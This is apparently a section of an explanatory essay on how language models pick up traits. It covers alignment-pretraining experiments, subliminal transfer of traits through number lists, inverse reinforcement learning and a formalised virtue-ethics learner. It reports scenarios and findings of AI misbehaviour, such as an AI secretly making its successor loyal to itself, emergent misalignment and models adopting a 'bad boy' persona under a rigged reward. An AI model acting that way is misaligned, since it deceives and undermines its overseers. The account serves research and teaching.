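Training text also includes descriptions of AI systems, in novels, news reports and research on their dangers. If a model learns that the Assistant is an AI, it may treat these descriptions as evidence of how the Assistant behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text.

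One mixture was ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI. In two more, about 1 per cent of the training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly. The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions based on articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions based on textbooks. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any fine-tuning:

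| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones changed the model's answers to questions for which it had seen no matching documents. Good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI from the training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the good examples show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on the filtered data has seen hardly any such choices. A learner that only counted what others do would miss the AI's reasons for rejecting the bad option.

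All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained with added bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Training on text about bad AI therefore does not necessarily make a model behave badly, and it may even make bad behaviour easier for later training to remove.

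The test measures which of two options a small model picks, and a capable model may act differently over a long task. The cost of training also ruled out repeating each condition. Adding good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can even acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything besides numbers, then fine-tune a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when someone asks for its favourite animal, it is more likely to name the cat.

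Cloud and colleagues explained this by the models' shared starting point, and a simplified version of the argument takes only a few steps. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and a small change Δ has made the teacher love cats. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between their outputs, the student's first step is a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

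Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the inputs are all numbers. If the two models start from different parameters, J differs between them, and the argument no longer holds.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The trait transferred best with add-ons of intermediate size and did not transfer when they trained all the parameters. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same introductory instruction as in training, but in 12.9 per cent when given no instruction. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent.

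Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer even when they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found that teacher and student need not share starting parameters, though it helps greatly if they do. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median rise among these students was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of training data differed, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models from different families, OLMo and Qwen.

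Some of the signal is in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent as much of the preference as they did from the original lists. OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36 per cent as much.

They also tried a method in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. This resembles DAgger, in which a demonstrator labels the situations that the learner reaches. The method passed on preferences more consistently than the number lists did, and with less training. A method that helps a learner recover from its own mistakes can therefore pass on traits that nobody meant to teach.

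It is less clear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments use teachers that like a particular animal, such as owls, so they can't show whether the student has learned to like owls or only to think of them more readily. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than they pick up the teacher's own trait.

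### Inferring a reward from example answers

A developer could instead use inverse reinforcement learning to ask what the writers of the example answers were trying to achieve. Cloning fits each token separately, but an early token can commit the model to a bad answer. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore train a policy together with a function v(s), which estimates how promising the text so far is. They minimise

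E_demo[λ(log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′))² − log π(a | s)],

where s′ is the text after the next token. The last term is the cloning loss. The expression in brackets is the reward that the policy implies, by the same formula that Gleave and Toyer give for maximum causal entropy IRL. Squaring it ties the probability of each token to the change in v, so the learner takes some account of where a token leads. Setting λ to 0 gives plain cloning.

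The researchers fine-tuned two families of Google models, T5 and PaLM 2, to summarise text and solve school mathematics problems. They also fine-tuned PaLM 2 to translate. Their method did as well as cloning or somewhat better, produced more varied answers, and was less prone to overfitting on small sets of examples. For the largest T5 model, each training update took 1,355 milliseconds instead of 1,031.

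They then checked whether the inferred reward was related to quality. On a summarisation task, the inferred reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with −0.05 for a score taken from the cloned model. The correlation was 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics, where only the final number counts. They had to mix some of the model's own answers into training to get consistent results, which is slower because the model has to generate them.

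These rewards measure how well a model does a task. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test whether the rewards capture a trait such as honesty, or whether a reward inferred from summaries would improve behaviour elsewhere. They suggest extending the method to pretraining text, but that text includes people with different goals, such as the liar and the doctor. A single reward function would not describe either of them accurately, just as one reward for all the café's customers would mix those who like the garden with those in a hurry.

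### Choosing whom to admire

Imitation spreads both good and bad traits, so it matters whom the learner imitates. In her exemplarist virtue theory, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski proposes that people identify good people through admiration, without first defining goodness, just as they can point to water without knowing its chemistry. They then study the people they admire to learn what makes them admirable. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) mentions saints, sages and heroes as exemplars, and notes that someone can gain or lose that status.

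*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) turns the theory into a procedure in formal logic. A learner admires another agent's action if the learner is pleased and believes that the action had positive total utility. An action's total utility is the value of the conditions it brings about minus the value of those it ends. An agent becomes an exemplar for a learner once the learner has admired its actions n times.

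The learner then looks for the exemplar's traits. A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩, where α is a type of action and σ is a general description of the situations in which the exemplar takes it. If the exemplar is truthful when talking with Jack and with Jill, the learner generalises to being truthful when talking with anyone. It uses anti-unification, which keeps what the examples have in common and replaces what differs with a variable. Two examples can be enough, but the method can also generalise so far that the result contains little information. From "Jill likes Jack" and "Jill loves Jim", it derives only that Jill has some relation to somebody.

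The researchers built this into an automated theorem prover and ran a small simulation of a marketplace. A seller correctly reported that one item was new and another was old. The learner inferred a form of honesty from this and then correctly reported a third item's condition, which took the prover 3.6 seconds.

The simulation tests only part of the theory, because the researchers told the learner that the seller was an exemplar. The learned trait is also narrower than honesty. The learner learns to state what it believes if doing so has positive utility, but this trait does not forbid lying.

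A deeper problem is that the formal version of Zagzebski's theory requires the learner to have a utility function before it can admire anyone, whereas in the original theory people find out what is good by admiring others. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled where that function comes from. They define a virtue as a trait that at least n virtuous agents have, but their formula omits the condition that the agents be virtuous. Taken literally, the formula would count any sufficiently common habit, such as leaving a café by the far door, as a virtue.

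Marks and colleagues similarly recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the text used to train language models. Tice and colleagues' good examples are an early version of this. In both cases, though, the developers decide whom the model should resemble.

### Policy, reward or rule?

Every trait of a language model is reflected in its policy, since the policy determines everything it writes. But attributing a trait to the model is useful only if the trait predicts what the model will do in situations its training did not cover, and a rule or a reward might predict this better.

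Govindarajulu and colleagues treat traits as rules for what to do in a type of situation. Emergent misalignment does not fit this description well. The rule "put security holes in code" covers all of Betley and colleagues' training examples but predicts nothing about how the model behaves on other subjects. The rule "harm the user" predicts more harmful answers than the model gave, since its answers to most of the questions chosen in advance were harmless.

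If a model had learned a reward for causing harm, that would explain why its misconduct spreads across subjects. Such a model would also be expected to plan towards harm and take opportunities to cause it, which tests based on single answers can hardly show. Even training with an explicit reward does not settle whether a model has learned a goal or a role. Wang and colleagues trained models with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, but some of the models referred in their written reasoning to taking on a "bad boy" persona, which sounds more like a role.

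The results fit best with the idea that training changes how likely the model is to answer as a certain kind of character in a given context. This would explain why misconduct varies with the subject, format and instructions, and why strengthening one internal feature can increase it. But the change is not always the same. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted a direction of internal activity associated with misconduct from a model trained on insecure code. Removing this direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

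A trait of this kind is an unreliable substitute for a norm. If a developer fine-tuned a delivery robot's language model on the behaviour of considerate customers, the robot might become more considerate in many buildings, including new ones, but still take the forbidden door when someone phrased an order in an unfamiliar way.
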